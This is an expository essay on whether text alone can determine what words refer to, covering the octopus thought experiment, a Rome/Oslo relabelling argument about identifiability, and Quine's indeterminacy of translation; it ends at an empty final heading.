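# Does text alone determine what words refer to?

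## What does it mean to ask whether text determines meaning?

Whether text alone determines what words refer to is an old question in the philosophy of language, and large language models have made it a practical one. A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text will continue from a very large amount of writing. In its pure form, it receives only strings of words, with no pictures, no objects to handle, and nobody to point at a thing and name it. Yet such programs write fluent English about stamps, bears and coconuts. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program could work out from the writing what the words stand for, and about whether the words it produces stand for anything.

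Two older arguments lie behind the dispute. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. By following the rules, the man gives sensible Chinese answers to Chinese questions without understanding either. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook, summarizes the problem by comparing a system that defines its symbols only through other symbols to a beginner who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more entries. Grounding is the usual name for whatever would connect the words to something outside language.

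### Form, reference, inferential meaning, interpretation

The *form* of the word "stamp" is what anyone can observe of it, such as its five letters in a row or the sound of someone saying it, apart from what the word is about. Its *reference*, in the postal sense, is the relation between the word and the things in the world it stands for, which are actual stamps.

A person who had never seen a stamp could still know that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters, which the post then delivers. The *inferential meaning* of "stamp" is the part of its meaning that consists of such relations to other words, including what follows from what. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this word to show how much meaning those relations can provide. They imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps made of pheromones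 for intelligent ants. All would count as stamps because of the job they do, although no speaker has ever considered them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as just one optional part of a word's meaning, which matters for some words and not for others.

The term *interpretation* comes from logic, where it means an assignment of an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. A predicate is an expression like "is a stamp" that is true of some things and false of others. The interpretation makes each sentence true or false. Suppose a desk holds a stamp, a key and a coin. One interpretation assigns the coin to the name "Lucky" and the set containing only the stamp to "is a stamp", so "Lucky is a stamp" is false. Another interpretation still assigns the coin to "Lucky" but assigns the set containing only the coin to "is a stamp". The sentence is then true, although its form has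 not changed.

### What a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. After "she stuck the stamp on the", it gives "envelope" a high probability and "soup" a low one. (Real systems often work with pieces of words, but that makes no difference here.) Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the text it is trained on.

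These next-word probabilities fix something larger. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", and the end of the text counts as one more word. If a text begins with "the" with probability 0.05, "stamp" follows with probability 0.001, "fell" comes next with probability 0.02, and the text then stops with probability 0.1, the string "the stamp fell" has a probability of one in ten million. Conversely, the probabilities of whole strings determine the probability of each next word. The probability of "fell" after "the stamp" is the total probability of all strings that begin "the stamp fell", divided by the total for all strings that begin "the stamp".

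A list of probabilities for every string holds the same information as a list of probabilities for every next word, and *text distribution* means either one. A real model only approximates it from a finite sample. An ideal learner with unlimited text would know it exactly, and would then have everything that text alone can supply. Anything further would have to come from the learner's own assumptions.

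The reason to expect the distribution of text to carry meaning is the distributional hypothesis, a working assumption in linguistics since the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Stamp" should therefore be closer to "postmark" than to "soup", but this only relates words to other words and does not yet connect any of them to a thing.

### The octopus

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. It grew out of arguments on Twitter over whether language models understand. In Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field (2025), Bender recalled that Koller had suggested writing an academic paper to end the dispute, and said that the paper did not end it.

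Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. They place conventional meaning between the expression and the intent, and it stays the same whenever people use the expression. They don't adopt a particular theory of conventional meanings and require only that these have interpretations, such as a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. Meaning and conventional meaning both connect expressions to something outside language, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner given only form has too little information to learn either connection.

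They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate desert islands. Earlier visitors left behind telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, which A and B use to type messages to each other. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time he learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. He also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and perhaps guesses that they are roughly interchangeable.

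O then grows lonely, so he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B. He handles small talk easily, because his replies only have to be consistent with what came before. But one day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it, and asks how it went and how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and could not build the catapult even if he had the means. He can tell that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied with praise, so he sends praise. A may well accept this. Bender and Koller argue that if she does, it is because she reads a meaning into the reply.

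Finally an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O has nothing useful to send. It would fail the test here, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear scene on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head. When they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", four of the five results gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They judged that GPT-2 could not do the sum and said they would argue the same of any pure language model.

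The bear example tests several abilities at once, because a helpful answer to A takes reasoning and invention as well as knowledge of what words stand for. A second thought experiment isolates that knowledge. A model trains on unlimited English text and a very large collection of photographs, with no labels or other links between the photographs and the text. It then gets a photograph and a question, such as how many dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the test is unfair. They argue that it is unfair because English text contains no information about which things outside language its speakers have in mind, and the photographs do not supply the missing link. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes some critics' reply that a match in structure between words and the world might supply it.

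### Being caught out, and not knowing what a coconut is

In the octopus story, Bender and Koller make a prediction about behaviour, that O will sooner or later send something that gives him away. They also make a claim about reference, that O cannot tell what "coconut" stands for. They expect him to give himself away because he cannot connect his words to the world.

Later evidence has gone against the prediction. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a critical essay by a researcher in the field, reports that GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, answered arithmetic questions correctly within weeks of its release. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, counts arithmetic as a clear failure of the prediction. MakeUseOf's *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness* found that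 the chatbot gave much the same advice for wolves as for bears, which was to stay calm, not run, and look big. This is far more sensible than hitting the animal and going to the shops, though it comes from a journalist's trial, not a controlled experiment.

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models design machines from standard parts, including machines for throwing, and ran the designs in a physics simulator. The models sometimes produced recognisable launchers with pivots, supports and counterweights, but they often made mistakes in the exact assembly, such as facing a part the wrong way or fixing it to the wrong neighbour. Their task was still harder than B's, since B had only to comment on a catapult that A had already designed.

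Current models give good advice on the tasks that were supposed to expose the octopus, but a weaker version of the prediction survives. According to Michael, Koller agreed in discussion that the claim was about *unrestricted* communication, which would *eventually* expose a learner that had seen only form. No finite run of successes can refute this version, so it predicts very little.

None of this affects the claim about reference. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, shows why by adding two islanders to the story, C and D, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and write to each other about nothing else. If O also taps their cable, he can send A excellent instructions, even though he has gained only more text and no contact with sticks. Contact does not guarantee good advice either. Gubelmann cites an observation by Sahlgren and Carlsson that only a few specialists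 could help A, though nobody concludes that everyone else does not understand English.

A written test only checks what a model writes. People who judge understanding by behaviour, as the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, may still feel that a model which passes every written test has learned all there was to learn. But if we put a coconut, a mango and a coil of rope in front of the octopus and asked him for the coconut, he would have no obvious way to choose, however skilled he was with the telegraph. He may have a less obvious way, depending on what the text distribution rules out, but a transcript of his good advice doesn't settle whether he does.

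### Two distinctions

Text might fit several accounts of what "coconut" refers to for two different reasons. One is what philosophers call *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits several hypotheses, one of which may still be true. For example, the surviving records fit Shakespeare eating bread and cheese on his twentieth birthday, and they also fit him eating herring, but he ate something, so one answer is true. The other reason is *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes one of the hypotheses the true one. For example, the play doesn't mention what Hamlet ate on his twentieth birthday, and nothing beyond the play could make an answer true.

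In Bender and Koller's octopus story, reference is underdetermined for O, the octopus. A knows what she means by "coconut", so there is a right answer, but the messages O intercepts on the cable don't supply it. The claim that reference is indeterminate is much more radical. It means that even A's whole life and surroundings would leave no fact about which things her word stands for. Evidence that a learner lacks some information cannot establish this by itself.

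Whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and things is also a different question from whether its words *bear* that relation. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the second question and point out that Bender and Koller were mainly asking the first. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano, and a friend who sends the same sentence by text message. The friend has said something about Peano, but the ants have only left a pattern that looks like a sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen ask which of these a language model's output resembles.

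Words can refer to something even when a reader cannot tell what it is from the text. For example, a clerk who copies an address in a script she cannot read doesn't know which street it names, but the letter still arrives. So a proof that no reader could recover reference from text would not settle whether the words in the text, or in a model's output, refer.

### Why a learner with nothing but text

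Few leading models now learn from text alone, as the octopus does, because developers also train them on images and on feedback about which answers people prefer or which solutions work. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that a defender of such systems could accept the grounding argument for pure language models but deny that it applies to models that process images and sound or control a body. Bender and Koller limited their own claim similarly, allowing that a model could learn some meaning from text that comes with grounding data. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) warns against using their argument to make strong predictions about models with such additional training.

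The text-only learner remains the clean test case because it separates the possible sources of information. A model trained on captioned photographs may have learned to pick out the coconut entirely from the captions. If a model could do so after training on text alone, with no labelled example at any stage, the information must have come from the text distribution or from the assumptions built into the learner.

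## How can two languages share every word statistic and still refer to different things?

If two languages had the same text distribution but their words referred to different things, a learner could not tell from text alone which of them it was reading.

Statisticians meet this problem whenever they study something they cannot observe directly. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, distinguish the distribution of the observations from the structure that generates it, and call two structures observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution. More observations only improve the estimate of that distribution, so no number of them can distinguish equivalent structures. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, summarise the usual definition, which is roughly that a quantity is identifiable if different values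 of it always produce different distributions. For language, the observations are strings of words, and the question is whether reference is identifiable from them.

### Exchanging the objects

The argument needs some account of how text comes about. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, offer a simple one. A speaker has beliefs about the world, which they represent as a world state w. The speaker chooses one sentence after another, with probabilities that depend on w and on the sentences so far. A reader sees the sentences but not w, so the text distribution is an average over all the states in which speakers might write:

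P(s) = Σ P(w) × P(s | w)

The sum runs over the world states. P(w) is how often speakers are in state w, and P(s | w) is the probability that a speaker in that state produces the string s.

P(s | w) depends on the interpretation, which determines what sentences are true in w, and on the speakers' habits, since nobody says everything that is true. Merrill and colleagues begin with what they call uniformly truthful speakers, who are equally likely to say any sentence they believe. The researchers acknowledge that real people don't talk like this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic easy.

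Now keep the world as it is and change what the words stand for. A *relabelling* π is a one-to-one exchange of objects that puts π(x) in the place of each object x. From any interpretation I, it gives a new interpretation I′:

- for every name n, I′(n) = π(I(n))
- for every predicate F, I′(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

Each name now stands for the replacement of its old object, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the objects it used to apply to, so a sentence of the form "n is F" is true under I′ exactly when it was true under I. The same holds for an expression like "is south of", which applies to pairs of objects, as long as both members of each pair are replaced. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth values of the parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs because the exchange leaves no object out and uses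 none twice. Every sentence therefore has the same truth value as before. Quine's proxy functions and Putnam's permutation theorem rely on the same kind of exchange.

The replacements need not resemble the originals. Two structures are *isomorphic* if their items can be paired one to one so that all recorded relations agree. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every probability model of a certain logical kind is isomorphic to one whose objects are all ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in a sequence. Sentences about cities could therefore have a matching reading in which they are all about numbers.

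Truth values alone don't determine what people say, so the speakers' habits must carry over too. This happens automatically with uniformly truthful speakers, because their choices depend only on truth. Other speakers have favourite topics. If speakers of the original language often talk about x, speakers of the new one must talk about π(x) just as often and in the same connections. If they do, every string has the same probability in both languages.

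### Rome and Oslo

Suppose the world contains only two cities, warm Rome and cold Oslo. People describe it with the names "a" and "b", the predicate "warm", and the word "not".

In Language 1, "a" names Rome, "b" names Oslo, and "warm" applies to warm cities. In Language 2, "a" names Oslo, "b" names Rome, and "warm" applies to cold cities. Everyone in both communities speaks truthfully.

| Sentence | Meaning in Language 1 | True? | Probability | Meaning in Language 2 | True? | Probability |
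|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is warm | Rome is warm | yes | 1/2 | Oslo is cold | yes | 1/2 |
| a is not warm | Rome is cold | no | 0 | Oslo is warm | no | 0 |
| b is warm | Oslo is warm | no | 0 | Rome is cold | no | 0 |
| b is not warm | Oslo is cold | yes | 1/2 | Rome is warm | yes | 1/2 |

The truth values and probabilities agree in every row. They also agree for longer texts. If every text has three sentences, eight texts contain only true sentences, and each has a probability of 1/8 in both languages.

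A larger vocabulary doesn't separate the languages, because the new words can follow the same exchange. Suppose the speakers add "is south of". The sentence "a is south of b" is true in Language 1 because Rome lies south of Oslo. In Language 2 the expression applies to the pair Oslo and Rome, so it means "is north of" in English, and the sentence is true there too. A dictionary doesn't separate them either. An entry that defines "cold" as "not warm" is correct in both languages, since in Language 2 "cold" applies to warm cities and "warm" to cold ones.

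Matching the two languages' statistics is slightly harder if the weather changes. On a day when both cities are warm, "a is warm" is true in Language 1 but false in Language 2, where it means that Oslo is cold. The text distributions average over days, so they can still agree if days when both cities are warm are as common as days when both are cold. Speakers of Language 2 then write on the cold days what speakers of Language 1 write on the warm ones. In that case, the text doesn't determine what whole sentences mean or what the names refer to.

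Another version works day by day. If "warm" in Language 2 applies to a city exactly when the other city is warm, then "a is warm" is true on the same days in both languages, even though "a" names Rome in one and Oslo in the other.

### What a learner can conclude

A learner who reads a text T and wants to know which language it is in can compare the two by Bayes' rule:

P(Language 1 | T) / P(Language 2 | T) = [P(Language 1) / P(Language 2)] × [P(T | Language 1) / P(T | Language 2)]

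The left side is the odds between the languages after reading. The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the text favours one language over the other. The two languages give every text the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. A learner who starts out thinking Language 1 twice as likely as Language 2 will still think so however much text they read. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) reproduces a common scale for the strength of such evidence, on which ratios from 1, the lowest value, to 3 are "not worth more than a bare mention".

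The learner can still find out something about the word "a". Suppose there is also a Language 3, in which "a" names Rome but "warm" applies to cold cities. The learner gives Language 1 a probability of 40%, Language 2 20% and Language 3 40%, so the probability that "a" names Rome is 80%. The first sentence it reads is "a is warm". No truthful speaker of Language 3 would say this, so the learner rules out Language 3, and the probabilities of Languages 1 and 2 rise to about 67% and 33%. The probability that "a" names Rome has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the odds between Languages 1 and 2 are still two to one. Sosa and colleagues make the general point that data can change beliefs about an unidentifiable quantity when they bear on something connected with it.

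The result holds for any learner whose only input is text, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the learner reads Language 1 and, when asked what "a" names, answers "Rome" with probability q. It must answer "Rome" with the same probability after reading Language 2, because the texts are statistically the same. It is therefore right with probability q in one language and 1 − q in the other, which averages to one half, no better than a coin toss.

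An ideal next-word model of Language 1 is therefore also an ideal model of Language 2. In *Thinking about the brain*, a set of lectures for physicists, Bialek (2002) observes that anyone with the full distribution of texts could generate samples that no statistical test would distinguish from real ones. He leaves open whether such a model could contain the meanings of words or whether these have to come from outside. In the Rome and Oslo case, samples from an ideal model of Language 1 would pass every statistical test as Language 2, but readers from one community would take "a is warm" to be about Rome and readers from the other would take it to be about Oslo.

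*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to Bender and Koller that if meanings affect form, a model can observe those effects and learn from them. This is correct, and it is how the learner ruled out Language 3, but Languages 1 and 2 have different meanings with the same effects. Merrill and colleagues prove a theorem about how far the objection applies to relations between the meanings of sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Text probabilities determine such a relation exactly when any two assignments of meaning that disagree about it give some text different probabilities. Languages 1 and 2 can agree on which sentences follow from which, so a learner could get all those relations right and still not know which city "a" refers to.

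The missing information can be as small as the answer to one yes-or-no question, as in the Rome and Oslo case. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) compares a hidden number in a family of artificial languages to a cryptographic key, because a learner who sees only assertions cannot work out what the expressions evaluate to without that number.

### Two languages, two worlds or two words

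The Rome and Oslo example has two languages in one world. The learner lacks a dictionary, but one reliable entry would be enough. If it knew that "warm" means warm and that Rome is the warm city, it could work out that "a" names Rome.

Speakers in two isomorphic worlds can also produce identical text by using words in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Its people call this liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the two populations write the same things about "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Both populations use the word in ordinary ways, and the difference in reference comes from their surroundings. Once chemists begin to publish, the texts will diverge, unless the match between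 the planets extends to every experiment and every chemical term. A reader who knew which planet a book came from could take "water" to mean the liquid found there, but a text-only learner would have to identify the planet from the text.

The ambiguity can also arise within a single language, when two words play interchangeable roles. Mandelkern and Linzen use another of Putnam's examples, a speaker who knows that elms and beeches are different trees but can't tell them apart. Suppose such speakers wrote all the text in a language, and exchanging "elm" and "beech" throughout any string left its probability unchanged. A learner could then know all about trees and understand every other word, and still not know which word went with which tree. Whether pattern alone can match words to things depends on whether the language has symmetries of this kind. "a" and "b" are not interchangeable, because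 "a is warm" is common and "b is warm" never occurs. "Elm" and "beech" are not interchangeable in actual English either, because some of its text is written by foresters and botanists, who can tell the trees apart.

Ordinary ambiguity is a different problem again. In a language that the reader already knows, a single sentence may fit several things the speaker could have meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the utterance without its context. The limit depends on how uncertain the meaning M remains given the utterance U, which they split into two parts:

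H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even with the context C, and I(M; C | U) is the information that only the context supplies. One of their tests uses about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can easily fill in. They calculate a maximum accuracy of about 93% for recovering the pronouns. A rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" reaches 85%, and the language models they tested did not do much better.

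Their systems, however, train on utterances paired with the correct meanings, which a text-only learner doesn't have. In the Rome and Oslo example, no sentence is ambiguous to the people who use it, so Cheng and Cotterell's theorem would permit perfect recovery. A text-only learner still could not choose between the two languages, because it has no pairs from which to learn how to decode the sentences correctly.

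### What the speakers would have to be like

Identical text is harder to achieve than it looks when speakers are assumed to choose uniformly among true sentences. People talk about what interests them, and the two communities live in the same world. Suppose both find Rome more interesting, so that 70% of all sentences are about Rome and 30% about Oslo. In Language 1, "a is warm" now has a probability of 0.7 and "b is not warm" has a probability of 0.3. In Language 2 the probabilities are reversed, because "a" refers to Oslo. If a learner who knows about this preference reads ten sentences, seven of which are "a is warm", the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1 in favour of Language 1. After a hundred sentences in the same proportions, it is more than 500 trillion to 1. The two languages produce the same text only if the speakers of Language 2 are as interested in Oslo as the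 speakers of Language 1 are in Rome.

The learner can use this evidence only if it knows a fact about the cities themselves, that people prefer to talk about Rome. If it knows only that people prefer one of the two cities, without knowing which, it can't tell which language produced the text, because Language 1 with a preference for Rome and Language 2 with a preference for Oslo produce exactly the same text.

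Koopmans and Reiersol give a statistical example in which an assumption makes a similar difference. Two quantities have a straight-line relation, and both are measured with errors that follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If the true values also follow a normal curve, any slope of the line fits the distribution of the measurements. If they follow a different curve, then under mild conditions the distribution fixes the slope, but only given the assumption that the errors are normal. Koopmans and Reiersol warn that investigators should base such assumptions on prior knowledge or simplicity, and not adopt them because they let the distribution fix the quantity of interest. The same warning applies to a learner that assumes speakers have familiar human interests, because that assumption may well be true but doesn't come from the text.

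This is a strong assumption for a full human language, though. English speakers write that warm baths are pleasant and that they look forward to holidays on warm beaches. If "warm" meant cold and the other words kept their meanings, a community that produced the same sentences would have to enjoy cold baths and cold beaches. A community with ordinary tastes would write different sentences, so its word statistics would differ. *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) attributes the strong correlation between word statistics and meaning to people's meaningful and systematic use of language. Speakers' habits help create that correlation, so changing the interpretation without changing the habits will usually disturb it.

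The formal argument therefore proves that languages with identical text and different reference are possible, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Even ten objects allow 3,628,800 relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing. But a learner could reasonably think that almost all of these require speakers unlike any known people, and so give them a tiny prior probability. If it gives Language 2 odds of one to a million against Language 1, it will probably be right about "a", though the text will not have changed those odds.

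Speakers of Language 2 don't always need odd interests. In the version where "a" names Oslo and "warm" applies to a city whenever the other city is warm, "a is warm" is true exactly when Rome is warm. People who care about the weather in Rome therefore have an ordinary reason to say it. Only what their words stand for is strange, which makes it harder to say what, apart from the text, would make it true that they were talking about Oslo.

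## What does Quine's indeterminacy of translation add?

Apart from text, the obvious evidence of what people's words refer to is how they behave around the things they mention. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who can gather this evidence by watching people speak and asking them questions. He argued that the linguist could still write conflicting translation manuals that all fit the evidence.

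### The linguist and the rabbit

In what Quine calls *radical translation*, a linguist translates the language of a people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Look, a rabbit", as a first guess.

The linguist can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose three of the people's sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will probably say only one of them, so the linguist won't learn that the speaker would have agreed to the other two. He therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. He also has to work out which words mean yes and no. If people answer "Evet" or "Yok", he can repeat their own remarks back to them. The answer he usually gets probably means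 yes, since people mostly agree with what they have just said.

These answers are the linguist's evidence for what Quine calls the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence. This is a pair of sets, one containing the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence and the other containing those that would prompt dissent. Quine uses "stimulation" to mean a short stretch of sensory input, such as a changing pattern of light on the eye. He does not mean the rabbit itself, because a convincing fake would prompt the same answer.

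The stimulation must also be able to change the speaker's answer. A speaker who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent to "My friend is tracking a giraffe" all day, whatever he is looking at. Quine therefore counts a stimulation as prompting assent only if the speaker would dissent after some other stimulation and then switch to assent after this one.

Quine calls a sentence an *observation sentence* if background knowledge makes hardly any difference to its stimulus meaning, so that speakers agree about when to assent to it. "Rabbit" is one, but "Bachelor" is not, because whether people assent to it at the sight of a man depends on what they know about his life. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist who translates one as the other, as a sentence, is correct. Quine accepts that there is a fact about whether such a translation is right.

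### What the word "gavagai" applies to

The difficulty begins when the linguist moves from the sentence "Gavagai" to the word "gavagai". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached rabbit part, such as an attached ear, and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. The word could refer to any of these, and speakers would assent to the sentence in exactly the same situations. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

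The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits. But he needs the local expression for "is the same as" to ask the question, and he has had to guess that too. A different guess about that expression cancels the evidence:

| What "gavagai" applies to | What the expression for sameness means | What the linguist has asked | Answer |
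|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | is the same as | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | yes |
| undetached rabbit parts | belongs to the same animal as | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? | yes |
| rabbit stages | is a stage of the same animal as | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? | yes |

Asking how many gavagais there are leads to the same problem, since the linguist must also guess which expressions mark plurals and numbers. Quine called this the *inscrutability of reference*. Nimtz (2005) notes in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine later wrote that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word. "Inscrutability" suggests a hidden fact, but Quine claimed there is no such fact.

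Quine never wrote a complete rival manual, which he said would require translating a whole language a second time from scratch. The rabbit example therefore leaves some doubt about whether a translator could keep up the compensating guesses through an entire language.

### Proxy functions

In his later essay "Ontological Relativity", Quine avoided this doubt by reinterpreting the whole language at once. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's definition of a *proxy function* as "any explicit one-to-one transformation" of the objects we talk about. The function gives a rule for finding each object's replacement, or proxy.

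A lecture handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), illustrates this with the sentence "Harry is tall". The rule replaces every object with the world minus that object. "Harry" now names the world minus Harry, and "is tall" now applies to the world minus any tall thing, and only to such things. The world minus Harry is the world minus a tall thing exactly when Harry is tall, so the sentence keeps its truth value.

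"Harry is the man at the door" keeps its truth value too, because the world minus Harry is the same object as the world minus the man at the door exactly when Harry is that man. The expression for "is the same as" and the number words can therefore keep their ordinary meanings, so the translator doesn't need to make any compensating changes. Nimtz points out that rabbit parts could not serve as proxies for rabbits in this way, because a rabbit has many parts and the exchange would not be one to one.

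Nimtz adds that a rival interpretation has to agree with the original in every possible situation, not just the actual one, because people assent to "It's raining" at some times and not at others. Making the exchange in each situation achieves this, and Putnam's permutation theorem uses the same step.

### Whole sentences

Proxy functions change what words stand for without changing when sentences are true. "Harry is tall" is true in the same situations whether "Harry" names Harry or the rest of the world. Quine's other thesis, the *indeterminacy of translation*, concerns whole sentences. It holds that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that are not even roughly equivalent. One translation might be true and the other false.

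Quine's argument in *Word and Object* starts from how little a linguist can translate directly. The linguist can translate observation sentences, and can recognise a word for "not" because adding it turns assent into dissent. To get any further, he has to cut sentences into words and pair these with English words. Quine calls such pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They must translate the observation sentences correctly, but they also produce translations of countless other sentences, many of which the linguist can't check independently. An extreme case is "Neutrinos lack mass", which no passing scene would prompt anyone to accept or reject. Quine held that a linguist could change many pairings together and still translate the observation sentences as before, while translating other sentences very differently.

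Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, discusses two further arguments that Quine published in 1970. Quine described one as pressing from above. All possible observations may not settle the choice between physical theories, so translating all of a foreign people's observation sentences may not settle which theory they hold. In an example that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, space might be infinite, or it might be a finite sphere in which everything shrinks as it approaches the edge, and no measurement would tell the difference. One translation manual might then attribute to the foreign physicists the belief that space is infinite, and another the belief that it is finite. These manuals would really conflict, because only the finite space has a centre.

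Quine's argument from below starts with the word "gavagai", which a linguist could translate as "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". He suggests that this choice might lead to materially different English translations of some long sentences containing the word.

Bostrom finds neither argument convincing. Theories with the same observable consequences may differ in structure, and the way a people formulate their theory could show which structure it has. Words such as "shrink" and "centre" also have everyday uses, and a translation would have to work for those uses too. In the argument from below, Quine says only that one could imagine such sentences with some plausibility. The thesis about whole sentences is therefore much less secure than the thesis about words, for which proxy functions provide explicit rival interpretations.

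### The linguist and the text-only learner

If the linguist also has everything the people have written, he has all the evidence a text-only learner has, plus what he sees and hears. Any interpretation that fits all his evidence must therefore fit the text, but many that fit the text will not fit the rest of his evidence.

Rome and Oslo provide an example of each. Suppose people also use "Warm" as a one-word sentence about the place where they are standing. In Language 2, where "warm" applies to cold cities, the sentence means that it is cold here. If a linguist standing in the Roman sun asks "Warm?", speakers of Language 1 will assent and speakers of Language 2 will dissent, so the linguist can tell from one answer which language they speak, which no amount of text could reveal.

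The question can't distinguish Language 1 from the stranger version, in which "warm" applies to a city exactly when the other city is warm. Suppose the one-word sentence also swaps the cities, so that someone who says it in Rome is talking about Oslo. The sentence is then true exactly when Rome is warm, so the speaker gives the same answers as a speaker of Language 1. This swap is a proxy function, with each city as the other's proxy, and it produces the kind of ambiguity Quine had in mind.

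The case against the text-only learner doesn't depend on Quine, because that learner couldn't rule out Language 2 even if the linguist's evidence always settled what every word refers to. If Quine is right, though, more data of the usual kind won't remove all of the ambiguity. More scenes and questions, like those given to a software version of his linguist in a 2026 experiment, could exclude Language 2 but not every proxy function.

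Quine also draws a conclusion that the argument about text does not need. Nimtz sets out the reasoning that Quine shares with the philosopher Donald Davidson in two premises:

- Facts about how speakers behave are all that determines what their words refer to.
- Those facts are compatible with indefinitely many, radically different interpretations.

It follows that many interpretations are equally correct, so reference is indeterminate. The argument about text requires only something like the second premise, with text in place of behaviour, and no assumption about what determines reference. On this argument, speakers of Language 1 could definitely mean Rome by "a", perhaps because of their dealings with the city, even though the learner has no way to find this out.

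### Is this only ordinary uncertainty?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine had described a familiar feature of all science. The evidence in physics always fits more than one theory, but physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky argued that a linguist choosing between translation manuals has no more reason to conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

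Quine answered that the choice between manuals would remain open even after we had settled on a complete theory of the physical world. Both manuals would fit that theory, so no fact would be left to decide between them. This would be a real difference between translation and physics, but the story of the linguist doesn't show that both manuals would fit, because it covers only what people are disposed to say and do. A complete physical theory would also cover their brains and the causal history of their words.

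Quine briefly considered brains, and allowed that a bilingual's nerves might link each sentence of one language to a sentence of the other. But he argued that another bilingual could have different links and still speak each language in exactly the same way. This shows only that people can behave alike while their brains differ. Chomsky could accept that and say that the two bilinguals mean different things.

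The dispute matters less for the text-only learner, because it can't tell Language 1 from Language 2 either way. If Chomsky is right, the learner's problem is an extreme case of ordinary underdetermination, while if Quine is right, some of the questions it can't answer have no correct answer.

### Do the odd readings fit everything people do?

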